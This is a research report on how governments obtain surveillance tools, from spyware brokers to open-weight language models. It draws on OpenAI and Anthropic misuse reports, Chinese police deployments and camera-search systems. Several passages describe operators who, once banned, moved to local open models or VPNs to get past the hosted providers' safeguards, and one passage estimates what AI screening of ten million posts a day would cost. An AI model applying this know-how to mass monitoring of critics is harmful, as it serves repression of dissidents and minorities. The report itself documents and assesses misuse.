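Middlemen have done more to weaken controls. According to Panagiotopoulos's summary of a later Atlantic Council report, the Israeli spyware company QuaDream founded a reseller, InReach, in 2017 to sell its product outside Israel and get round the EU's export controls. In 2021 Bangladesh obtained Intellexa's product through two intermediaries, one of them a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. In Mexico, ten resellers handled Pegasus, and their contracts appear to have disguised both the product and NSO's role. Evasion can be cheap, since brokers typically add 10 to 15 per cent to the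 price of an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

These arrangements all predate the American blacklisting, so they are evidence of how sellers avoided licensing and publicity, not of how they responded to the newer measures. The report recommends requiring brokers to disclose their suppliers and owners before a government signs a contract.

Serbia had a different kind of substitute in NoviSpy, which does not need an expensive zero-click attack because officers can install it while they hold a detained person's phone. They did so in 2024 with the help of phone-unlocking tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite, which said in February 2025 that it had stopped some Serbian customers using its products. The new version of NoviSpy turned up the following year. If NSO cut Serbia off completely, the police could still spy on people they detain, but they would find it much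 harder to reach a university rector who had never handed over his phone.

### Whether governments use less spyware

Apple's warnings to users are the broadest regular signal of mercenary spyware. In August 2026 Apple warned users in 110 countries (Leong, 2026, *Apple Sounds Mercenary Spyware Alarm For Millions Of iPhone Users*). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware* described the increase in warnings as unusually large. Another round began around the start of November and covered 99 countries (Smalley, 2026, *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*). One recipient, the Turkey bureau chief of Middle East Eye, said it was his third warning that year.

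These figures can't establish that abuse is rising, because Apple may have become better at detecting attacks and does not publish how many people it warns. The drop from 110 countries to 99 between the two rounds doesn't show that abuse fell either, since the same government can attack targets in many countries. Still, the number of countries is hard to reconcile with a steep decline.

Data on software flaws also suggest that the industry is busy. In 2025, for the first time, analysts attributed more attacks on previously unknown flaws to commercial surveillance vendors than to state hacking groups, according to a daily.dev summary of a Dark Reading article. These counts include only the attacks that researchers detect and can attribute, and they cover both sanctioned and unsanctioned vendors.

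Technical fixes are the only measure that has clearly limited what the spyware can do. Citizen Lab believes that Apple's updates have disabled the exploit used against Kontić. If so, no Pegasus customer can use it on an updated iPhone. The effect lasts until NSO finds or buys another flaw. Đokić's phone was also infected by a zero-click attack in 2026, and Citizen Lab has not said whether that attack used the same exploit.

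## Open-weight language models in surveillance tools

Cameras, network filters and phone interception collect far more than officials can review. Pakistan's interception system, for example, can monitor more than four million people at once, too many for any agency's staff to follow. Governments have therefore searched for keywords, read samples or concentrated on a few targets. Language models can now do much of the reading. Open-weight models are free to download, so a government can get one without a contract, a loan or a supplier's consent.

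### What a language model adds

A keyword filter finds only the words on its list, so it misses a joke that avoids them and flags an innocent post that contains one. A language model can answer questions about a text put to it in ordinary language, such as whether the writer is urging people to join a demonstration. It can also translate the text, assign it to a category or condense a hundred posts into a paragraph. These uses all depend on material the government already has, so a ministry with no intercepts, police files or access to social media gains little.

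The best evidence of what language models do for security agencies comes from Claude, which is not an open model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Claude's American developer Anthropic, lists surveillance as one of seven areas in which the company caught people misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) gives examples from the report. In one, a religious affairs intelligence office in China that had needed many teams of analysts now runs as a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

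Other gains were smaller. One system automated an amount of reading that one person could do. It reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign media articles a day, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an article on the digital rights site anoni.net.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. If he is right, the main effect will be more surveillance of the kinds of people governments already watch.

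The surveillance users had Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not its strongest, Fable and Mythos. In September 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence tasks and found that they typically performed between Sonnet and the Mythos class. Anthropic competes with the developers of these models, so it has some interest in showing that they are dangerous. But if its tests are accurate, the best open-weight models could already do much of the work that these operations gave to Claude.

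### The cost of reading ten million posts

Suppose a government collects ten million short social media posts a day and wants to find calls to protest. A reader who spends ten seconds on each post gets through 2,880 in eight hours, so the job needs about 3,470 readers every day. If each reader works five days a week, the government must employ about 4,860.

The best figures on pay come from Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. They collected 100 Chinese job advertisements for online content reviewers, posted in 2025. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840).

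A language model's workload is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each post takes 200 tokens for the text, the question and the answer, ten million posts a day come to 2 billion tokens, or 60 billion in a 30-day month. At an assumed computing cost of $1 per million tokens, which is deliberately high for a small model, the monthly bill is $60,000.

The model will make mistakes, so staff have to check what it flags. Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million posts really are calls to protest, and that the model catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of all the other posts. It then flags

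0.95 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 100,940

posts a day. Checking them takes 35 readers on duty, or 49 on the payroll.

| | Staff alone | Small model, with staff checking |
|---|---|---|
| Readers employed | 4,861 | 49 |
| Pay per month | $2.0–4.1 million | $21,000–41,000 |
| Computing per month | None | $60,000 |
| Total per month | $2.0–4.1 million | $81,000–101,000 |

The model is 25 to 40 times cheaper than human readers. At the lower salary, computing would have to cost about $34 per million tokens to erase that advantage. The advantage shrinks where wages are lower, but the model would still be about seven times cheaper than readers paid $100 a month.

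The comparison overstates the money saved, because hardly any government would hire 4,861 people for this. Without a model, it would search for keywords or read a sample, so the model mostly lets it read more. The savings are also smaller for harder work. Ryan and colleagues cite a report that an AI system for prosecutors in Anhui province cut the time they spent reviewing cases by 50 to 70 per cent, a two- or threefold gain in speed.

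In the example, more than 99 per cent of the flagged posts are innocent. If police acted on the flags without checking, they would wrongly suspect about 100,000 authors a day. This has happened on some scale with older software. Ryan and colleagues describe a policing platform in Xinjiang that wrongly classified some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow it without question.

### "Peer Review"

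OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes the best-documented case of an open-weight model in a surveillance tool. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it thought were probably run from China. The users wrote in Chinese, during mainland business hours, and seemed to type by hand. OpenAI named the operation "Peer Review" because the accounts promoted and reviewed surveillance tools.

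Some ChatGPT users had it write what looked like sales pitches for a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the product collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and mainly looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that they had sent their findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

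Another account in the group asked ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to run this tool. The model named most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, from the American company Meta, used through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B is small enough for a good desktop machine. The same account mentioned Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model while working on code for analysing malicious software.

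Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said it was the first AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind the company had uncovered, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*.

OpenAI could see only what the users typed into ChatGPT. It saw no sign of the tool running on its own models, and *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) states that the company did not know "whether, how, or where" anyone had deployed the code. OpenAI could not verify the sales pitches, and it could not find online the comments the users had generated about Chinese dissident organisations. The evidence therefore shows that someone was building a monitoring tool around an open-weight model and describing it as a product for the Chinese authorities, but not that the tool worked, that any agency received its reports, or that anyone suffered as a result.

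In this case China was the importer, and the model came from the United States. Worries about cheap AI exports mostly concern Chinese models, but a developer anywhere can supply a foreign security service without knowing it. Meta's decision to publish Llama may have made little difference, because whoever ran the account already knew of Qwen and DeepSeek. Replacing one downloadable model with another takes far less effort than Pakistan's switch from Sandvine's filter to Geedge's.

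OpenAI's ban took away the users' help with debugging and sales writing. It could not affect a copy of Llama on their own computers.

### Later company reports

OpenAI and Anthropic have since described several more tools of this kind. Most of the users asked for help with a plan or a document, so there is little evidence that anyone built or used the tools.

| Report | What the users described | Open-weight model named | Evidence of use |
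|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A social media "probe" that scanned for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client | None | Unverified |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A system that compared transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs | None | A proposal only |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | AI for monitoring and profiling critics in one Chinese province | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | The user's own status report |
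| OpenAI, June 2026 | A system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings | None | A concept only |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Files on individuals in Mali, built from mobile operators' data | Not identified | Anthropic reports that the government deployed it |

The first two cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It notes that the users seemed to be individuals and that the reports offered only a limited snapshot. In the June case, described in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the users wrote like people in China's public security system. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words on storing and managing data but nothing on how to collect it.

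The strongest evidence of Chinese police using open-weight models is a February 2026 case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to one status report, 300 people worked on these operations in a single province. The user claimed that teams there had tried DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI understood that the AI used in these operations was mainly downloaded models running on local machines.

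OpenAI checked some of the user's other claims against public sources. It found a hashtag from a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi and a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, both of which matched the user's account. These matches make the user more believable in general, but OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams used or how well they worked.

ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. The user later returned with a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, though the posts that OpenAI found had hardly any viewers. The teams also had hundreds of people writing posts, so it is unclear whether an open-weight model took ChatGPT's place.

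### DeepSeek in Chinese policing and prisons

Chinese agencies have been more open about using DeepSeek than anyone abroad has been. Ryan and colleagues collected police announcements, tenders, state media reports and job advertisements. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for the study.

In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city and helps direct the police. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to map prisoners' characteristics, communications and family backgrounds, and to predict trends in their behaviour. In March 2025 Shanghai's prosecutors added DeepSeek to their work on building an AI system for handling cases. If that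 system recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and complete an approval form.

Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the claimed capabilities may be marketing or propaganda. They judge that generative AI in the city brains is still at an early stage. The announcements are good evidence that agencies installed DeepSeek, or wanted people to think so, but weak evidence of what DeepSeek changed.

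Models do much of the initial screening in censorship. They scan posts in bulk and remove or flag suspect ones within seconds, while people judge satire, coded language and shifts in the party line. Reviewers are also expected to report the system's errors so that engineers can improve it. Much of the software comes from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which have their own models and sell censorship tools to smaller companies, so a Chinese agency could get most of what it wants without open weights. Open weights matter more to governments without domestic companies like these.

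The clearest technical limit is that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models are too weak in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor them well. Companies have little reason to invest in these languages because so few people speak them, so the Chinese state is funding the work. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in all four languages, and one of its stated aims is a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a telecoms company, advertised for help moving a Tibetan model onto Huawei servers.

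Demand for these models may be growing because of China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically do the work of enforcing so broad a law. They infer this from the law's scope, but ASPI's evidence shows that the state had begun building the tools before the law existed.

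Hong Kong announced plans in September 2026 for its own AI-powered City Brain, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

### What importing governments are known to have done

Very little of this evidence concerns governments that import their surveillance technology. The table sorts the examples by strength of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Limits |
|---|---|---|
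| Confirmed use | Mali runs a system that compiles files on individuals, using models on its own computers | Anthropic is the only source, and Axios does not name the models |
| Procurement record | None known | |
| Seller's claim or project | Someone used Claude to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf | Anthropic banned the account before the platform was operating, and no open-weight model is known to have been involved |
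| Speculation | Chinese opinion-monitoring systems will spread to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme | The sources describe Chinese research aims |

The first group contains one case, and the evidence for it comes from one company, Anthropic. In Mali, where the army took power in 2020, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators and assembles files on people. Anthropic banned the account, but the government ran the platform locally on other models. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* describes what is very probably the same case, without naming the country, and reports that the system ran entirely on a local model, so Anthropic could not disable it.

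Since Anthropic does not let customers run Claude on their own machines, the replacements were almost certainly open-weight models. Axios does not report whether the files covered the government's critics, so it is unclear whether Mali's system counts as digital repression or only surveillance. This evidence includes no confirmed case of an importing government using a named open-weight model against its opponents.

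The case still shows how closed and open models can be used together. Claude supplied the engineering skill, much as Huawei's technicians reportedly did for the Ugandan police, and the local models then let the government continue without Anthropic. Klein said Anthropic had seen other actors switch to open models when its safeguards became too much trouble.

The laboratory at Minzu University says that it collects online material from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative and intends to build monitoring tools for them. A 2022 Chinese industry white paper called for language technology to help with "maintaining stability" in China and its neighbours. These plans would let Chinese agencies watch people abroad, but they aren't evidence that importing countries such as Kazakhstan or Nepal have bought or received such a system. ASPI's view that Chinese surveillance technology is unlikely to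 stay in China is a reasonable forecast, given the history of cameras and filters.

### Whether local models protect dissidents

Open-weight models could also help the people these systems target. A journalist who runs a model on a laptop can translate a leaked document or summarise a court file without sending it to a company. In the "Peer Review" case, OpenAI could read the operators' code, their sales pitches and what seemed to be one user's annual performance review. It could also read a dissident's conversations, and a court could order it to hand them over.

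Some activists have no lawful alternative to open-weight models. Anthropic restricts access to Claude by region, and some of the surveillance operators in its report used VPNs to get around this. A dissident in the same country would have to use one too, and risk losing the account or attracting attention. A downloaded model keeps working offline, including during an internet shutdown.

There is much less evidence that dissidents use local models, although the tools exist. On 31 October 2026 the company Interpretic AI published a version of Qwen3.8-27B with its political censorship removed, after measuring how often the original censored its answers to political questions in Chinese. Anyone can download the modified version, but its release is not evidence that any activist has. No survey or documented case seems to show how common such use is. The benefit to dissidents is plausible but almost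 unmeasured, as is the harm from importing governments' use of the same models.

Running a model locally also does not remove what its developer trained into it. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), another anoni.net article, the problem with Qwen's political answers applies whether people run the model themselves or use it through a service. Interpretic AI, which made the measurements, publishes modified models, so it has an interest in finding faults in the originals, and nobody had replicated its results by 1 November. But in a test with 200 politically sensitive images, Ryan and colleagues also found that at least one Chinese model censored its answers even when accessed through an American provider. A Uyghur exile who asks such a model about Xinjiang may get a false answer, even if running it locally keeps the question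 private.

A local model also cannot protect a phone or laptop that is already compromised. Pegasus can read what is on the device, and Serbian police have installed NoviSpy on a phone in their custody. Local models protect against a company logging conversations and a government compelling that company to share them, which is less protection than advocates sometimes suggest.

Governments probably gain more than dissidents from the same open-weight model because they have more data to use with it. Mali's system was useful because the state could draw on mobile operators' records. Activists have no comparable data on the security services. They gain privacy and save time, but these benefits do not grow with the amount of data available.

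### Why use is hard to detect

Researchers found most of the older exports through loan agreements, company announcements and shipping records, and found spyware through the traces it leaves on phones. Downloading a model requires no payment or shipment, and the developer does not learn who is running the copy. Download counts help little, because one copy can serve a whole ministry and a contractor can download it for the ministry.

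Nearly every case here came to light because somebody also used a hosted American model for a side task, such as fixing code, writing a sales pitch or editing a report. If the "Peer Review" programmer had instead asked a copy of Qwen running on the same computer as Llama for help with the code, OpenAI would have had nothing to find. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless operators and people who prefer American services. Three Citizen Lab researchers noted in an October 2026 commentary that Anthropic's report covers only what one company could detect over a short period and that some attributions are uncertain.

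OpenAI wrote that judging the impact of "Peer Review" would need information from the operators of any open-source models involved. When a security service runs the model on its own machines, the service is the only such operator.

The people being watched can't easily find out either. Apple can warn iPhone owners about spyware because they are its customers. A person whose posts a ministry analyzes with its own copy of Llama has no relationship with Meta, and the analysis leaves no trace on their phone.

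Surveillance that uses open-weight models can still leave some traces. A social media company may notice someone collecting millions of posts. Chinese police forces boast about their systems and publish tenders, and other governments' tenders might also mention models. Leaks like the one from Geedge could reveal far more, but they depend on luck. Buying the machines to run a large model also leaves records, but a model as small as the one in "Peer Review" doesn't need hardware that would stand out.

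The lack of a transaction also undermines the best method for measuring effects. Carter and Carter could compare countries before and after a Huawei project because each project had a date and many countries received none. Every country with computers gets access to an open-weight model on the day its developer publishes it, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers could instead compare countries, or language groups within a country, by how well the models handle their languages. If a new model read French well and Bambara badly, it would help Mali's government monitor French speakers more than Bambara speakers, and arrests in the two groups might then differ. Testing this would require arrest records by language, which few governments are likely to publish.

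## Cameras, chips, cloud services and models sold together

A government that downloads a free model still has to pay for computers to run it, cameras or phone records to supply its data, and people to connect the parts. These purchases have sellers, contracts and dates, as Huawei's networks and Uganda's cameras did. If AI exports repeat the earlier pattern, the evidence is more likely to be in these purchases than in the model.

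### What a free model replaces

A surveillance system that uses AI has roughly seven layers.

| Layer | What it does | Does a free model replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | Collect the video, calls or posts | No |
| Chips | Do the calculations | No, but a small model needs fewer of them, or older ones |
| Data centre or cloud | Houses the chips and stores the data | No, though a small system fits in an office |
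| Model | Interprets the data | Yes |
| Application | Gives officers a search box or a list of alerts | Partly, because a model can write much of the code |
| Engineers | Install the system, connect it to police records and repair it | Partly, for the same reason |
| Finance | Pays for the rest | No, though it reduces the bill |

Older safe-city packages included recognition software with the cameras, and much of what Zambia paid went to radios, towers and buildings. A free model saves little on such a package. Needing fewer engineers may matter more, since one consultant used Claude to help build Mali's system for compiling files on people.

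Chips are less of an obstacle to surveillance than to training large models. The Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean research centre, studied publications from North Korean universities and concluded that the country probably had working facial recognition and voice analysis. The systems ran on hardware that mostly dated from 2016 to 2018 or had been smuggled in second-hand, according to the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter *AI for Individual Rights*.

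### Malaysia's two-day national model

Malaysia came closest to buying the full combination of Chinese hardware and an open-weight model. In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that the country would use Huawei's Ascend chips and adopt DeepSeek as its national language model. Two days later the trade ministry said the government had neither endorsed nor reviewed the project, according to The Wire China, a news site about China's economy. Sharma (2026) writes in the Lawfare article *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the retraction came within a day, and connects it to American pressure.

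A Malaysian academic told The Wire China that the country's ministries sometimes conflict because they communicate badly, which could also explain the reversal. But a former deputy trade minister said that an agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would attract unwelcome attention from Washington. Malaysia's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the main companies building its AI infrastructure and mentions no Chinese company.

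Neither account gives a price for the Huawei plan, and its stated purpose was a general national model, with no role in policing.

A smaller Chinese-Malaysian product, the chatbot NurAI, did reach the market in August 2025, when Malaysia's deputy prime minister launched it. NurAI offers answers in line with Islamic law, and the Malaysian company Zetrix presents it as a collaboration with DeepSeek. Zetrix says its target customers include "government agencies pursuing digital Shariah compliance", a use that could involve policing private conduct. The Wire China reports this marketing but no sale to such an agency. When its reporter asked NurAI about the Uyghurs, the answers matched the Chinese government's justifications for its policies.

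### Cambodia and Saudi Arabia

Cambodia's purchase looks much more like an African safe-city project. HRF reports that the interior ministry launched a "Smart Police" system in Phnom Penh in 2026, with 487 cameras that can identify people and track vehicles. All the cameras send video to a new command centre. Regional security companies with Chinese backing are providing money and technical support, and have promised to add more cameras.

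HRF gives no price and does not say which software recognises the faces. It warns that the government could use the system to identify critics. That fear is reasonable in a country that punishes dissent, but HRF reports no case of it happening. The system may not contain a language model. Police in many countries were already buying cameras that match faces and vehicles a decade ago.

Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Municipalities and Housing signed cooperation agreements with Huawei, ByteDance and Lenovo covering smart-city systems, data centres and AI tools for running cities, but HRF acknowledges that the details are unclear. The ministry is not a police agency, and there is no published price or evidence of use against citizens. A planning department could use such tools to manage traffic and building permits, although the security services might later get access to the data.

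Huawei has opened a cloud region (a group of data centres serving one area) in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. Sharma treats this as a case of growing dependence and does not connect it to Egypt's censorship.

These examples are poor evidence that free models drive sales of surveillance packages. The one plan that clearly paired Chinese hardware with an open-weight model collapsed within days. Cambodia's system, the clearest example of one built for policing, would have made sense to its buyer before open-weight language models existed.

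### Searching video by written description

Language models have entered camera systems mainly through search. An officer types "white van" or "person wearing a hat and black clothing" and the system returns matching clips. Hikvision (2025) announced a video recorder with this feature, called AcuSeek, in June 2025 and took orders for it worldwide. In September it added the search to two of its main management platforms, so customers could use it across larger systems.

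Search tools of this kind usually convert both pictures and words into lists of numbers. During training, the software learns to give a picture and an accurate description of it similar lists. The system can then score how well a stored image fits a query:

score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the list for the image, v is the list for the officer's words, and a higher score means a better match. The system can calculate u for every image as it records, so a search only has to calculate v and find the highest scores. This method fits Hikvision's description of software that extracts features from the footage and aligns them with the meaning of the words.

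Hikvision, which sells AcuSeek, claims the product cuts an investigation from 45 minutes of manual review to under 10 seconds, according to the trade publication asmag. Officers still have to check the clips and find the person.

Searching footage by written description also removes a limit on what imported cameras can do. Facial recognition can name someone only if the police have a photograph of them to compare. A search by description doesn't require one, so police in a country without a national register could follow a woman in a red coat from a protest to her front door, if there are cameras along the route, and learn her name there.

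The feature also makes new kinds of targeting easy. Hikvision advertises searches for people who are not wearing a required helmet. The same function might find women without a headscarf, although Hikvision does not advertise that. The American Civil Liberties Union points out that a user could ask a system to report any Black man who enters a neighbourhood. It also warns that these models are unreliable, citing tests by IPVM, a surveillance industry research firm.

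The evidence of police use comes from inside China. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times investigation based on more than a dozen procurement documents. A tender from Yaodu, in Sichuan, called for about 175 high-definition cameras with video analysis. Police in Datong sought Hikvision cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing. A Hikvision manager told the Financial Times that police no longer need to review footage by hand. Hikvision does not name any foreign police force as a customer in its announcements.

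AcuSeek runs on Guanlan, Hikvision's own model, which the company describes as proprietary. Buyers get the model as part of the equipment, much as buyers of older systems got facial recognition. However, a contractor could probably build something similar from free parts. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that the most downloaded model on the sharing site Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small one for describing videos in words. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had adapted it from Alibaba's Qwen. Software could use such a model to write a description of every clip, and officers could then search the descriptions.

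Police in the Indian state of Gujarat plan a hackathon in which students, researchers and companies will build tools to connect the state's 80,000 police cameras, scan live video and match people against watchlists, according to a later issue of HRF's *AI for Individual Rights*. If this works, a police force that already has cameras could add AI without buying it in a package from Hikvision or anyone else.

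### How much AI is in Kabul's cameras

The same issue of HRF's newsletter reports that the Taliban have installed more than 90,000 Chinese-built cameras in Kabul since returning to power in 2021. People often cite the system as an example of AI surveillance sold to a repressive government, but there is little evidence that it uses much AI.

The 90,000 figure goes back at least to July 2024, when The Sun Daily's *90,000 CCTV cameras installed in Afghanistan's Kabul* (2024) attributed it to the Taliban interior ministry's spokesman. Pajhwok Afghan News' *How is Kabul monitored via security cameras?* reports a police figure of about 85,000. In September 2026 the ministry put the national total at more than 100,000, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Afghanistan. All these counts come from the Taliban authorities.

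The supplier is also uncertain. When the ministry announced an earlier total of 62,000 cameras in August 2023, it did not reveal how it had obtained them or whether anyone had helped install them, according to Siddique's *The Azadi Briefing*. Bloomberg reported that month that Huawei had reached a verbal agreement with the Taliban on a surveillance system. Huawei told Reuters that "no plan was discussed", while the Taliban's spokesman described a "simple chat", according to Dawn's *Taliban looking to emulate US mass surveillance network*. The cameras may well be Chinese, since the two largest Chinese makers sell worldwide, but ordinary traders can import cameras without a Chinese company designing or running the system.

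Pajhwok's reporter described a control room with dozens of screens and just over 30 staff, who watch live video and call a police station when they see an accident, a fire or a suspicious vehicle. Some cameras can turn and zoom, and others read number plates automatically, which is a simple, old form of AI. The police spokesman said the centre could clearly identify people's faces, but an officer with a zoom camera can do that without software. Other officials have claimed that the system has facial recognition. HRF reports this claim but does not treat it as established.

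The system has so few staff that it would gain a lot from better software. If 30 people worked at the same time and each watched 16 cameras, they would cover 480 of the 85,000 cameras, or about one in 177. Without software to choose what they see, almost all the footage would go unwatched unless someone had a reason to look it up.

Prices from other provinces are a rough guide to what the Taliban are buying. In April 2026 the Afghan Ministry of Interior Affairs' *Installation of 100 Security Cameras in Aybak City, Samangan Province* (2026) put the cost of 100 cameras at just over two million afghanis. Amu TV's *Taliban continues installing CCTV cameras amid privacy concerns* converts three million afghanis to $41,000. At that rate, each camera in Aybak cost about $270, which buys a camera and perhaps some cable. Uganda's contract with Huawei cost more than $22,000 per camera installed, because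 it also covered command centres and a network.

Some Afghan projects cost much more. The Afghan Ministry of Interior Affairs' *Dozens of Security Cameras Installed in Mahmood Raqi City* (2025) reports spending 20 million afghanis on "dozens" of cameras in Kapisa province. If that means fewer than 100, the cost per camera was at least ten times that in Aybak. The price might cover better cameras, recorders or software, but the ministry described the equipment only as modern. The Aybak price therefore can't be used to estimate costs in Kabul.

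The interior ministry told TOLOnews, an Afghan broadcaster, that Kabul's cameras had helped police arrest criminals and prevent some incidents. The police deny any misuse. Women in Kabul have said they feel constantly watched. HRF quotes a former teacher who told an interviewer that officials "are waiting for you to break their laws". Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* (2023) warned of the danger to women while the network was still growing.

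The evidence of repression is much stronger than the evidence that cameras contribute to it. UN monitors recorded public floggings and arrests over hairstyles between April and June 2026, according to UN News' *A hijab inspection, a slap, a warning letter* (2026). Officials stopped a woman for buying groceries alone and slapped the shopkeeper who had served her. Inspectors can do all of this without cameras. Cameras would contribute more if police used them to find women whom no inspector had seen, but no public case shows this.

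Kabul could nevertheless add much more AI without replacing its cameras. According to The Decoder, some Chinese agencies are keeping their old cameras and changing only the computers that process the video. Kabul's police say they store recordings for three months. If 85,000 cameras record continuously, the archive holds about 184 million hours of video, which text search would make usable. The police would need compatible recorders, good enough pictures and many computers, so they would have to spend money even if the model were free.

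### Downloads and government use

Chinese models have spread quickly among developers. According to Luong, they overtook American models in total downloads from Hugging Face in August 2025 and made up seven of the ten most downloaded models there at the end of that year. The Wire China puts the American share of downloads at 16 per cent in November 2025, down from 60 per cent four years ago. By August 2026 developers had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and published over 200,000 modified versions, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila.

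These are worldwide totals, so they do not show how many downloads came from poorer countries or from governments. They also overstate the number of users, because automated software can download the same file repeatedly.

A second widely quoted figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Chinese open models' share of its traffic rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) seems to report the same rise, but as a share of all "global AI workloads". OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models, so they probably use cheap Chinese ones more than other people do.

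Fedasiuk also writes that DeepSeek and Qwen are becoming the default for developers in much of the developing world. The Wire China's reporting from Indonesia suggests that people other than developers use them much less. Damar Juniarto, who runs an AI research institute there, worked with students at ten universities and found that they mostly used ChatGPT and that none used Qwen or DeepSeek daily. An Indonesian partner of Huawei's cloud business had signed up 60 to 80 clients, of whom ten had shown interest in AI models. A researcher at Lab45, a Jakarta think tank, estimated that fewer than a tenth of Indonesian technology companies used AI at all.

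Lab45's researcher also said that Indonesian developers "will always pick the cheapest one", even though they think Claude is better. Students may also be choosing the cheapest option, since basic ChatGPT is free and a downloaded model needs a good computer. These are a few people's observations in one country, and Indonesia's weak funding for AI may make it unusual.

Confirmed government use is even rarer. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has adapted models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to work better in Southeast Asian languages, but Singapore is rich and the purpose is not surveillance. Malaysia's trade ministry disowned its DeepSeek plan. Mali's security authorities run local models, but the models' names are not in Anthropic's published account. A billion downloads is therefore good evidence that governments can easily get Chinese models, but it provides almost no information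 about how many governments use them on their citizens.

### Whether free models lead to paid infrastructure

Sharma argues that a free model, like Huawei's cheap network equipment, gets a country started. The country then needs chips, data centres and trained staff, which Chinese companies are ready to supply. As its engineers build more around one supplier's products, switching to another becomes expensive.

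There are signs that Chinese companies want their open models to lead buyers to Chinese chips and cloud services. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said the company benefits from open models because they increase demand for computing. They attribute much of the 34 per cent growth in Alibaba's cloud revenue in the September 2025 quarter to developers who build on Qwen and rent Alibaba's servers. That revenue includes customers in China, so it does not show how many foreign buyers do the same.

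Luong's paper for the congressional commission makes a different argument, though it is sometimes read as making the same point. It describes two cycles that strengthen China's own industry. In one, developers improve open models and publish the results, which other companies build on. In the other, factories that use the models produce data that makes later models better. Both cycles could operate without any foreign ministry becoming dependent on Chinese servers.

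The opposing view is that an open model ties a country to its supplier less than any other part of the technology it imports, because the owner of a downloaded copy can keep it forever, run it on any suitable machine and replace it with another. Foong Chee Mun, head of the AI unit of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, calls open source "something that you can control". His company trained its own models on American Nvidia chips, drawing on published research from Chinese laboratories. China similarly presents its models to developing countries as a route to digital sovereignty, according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026).

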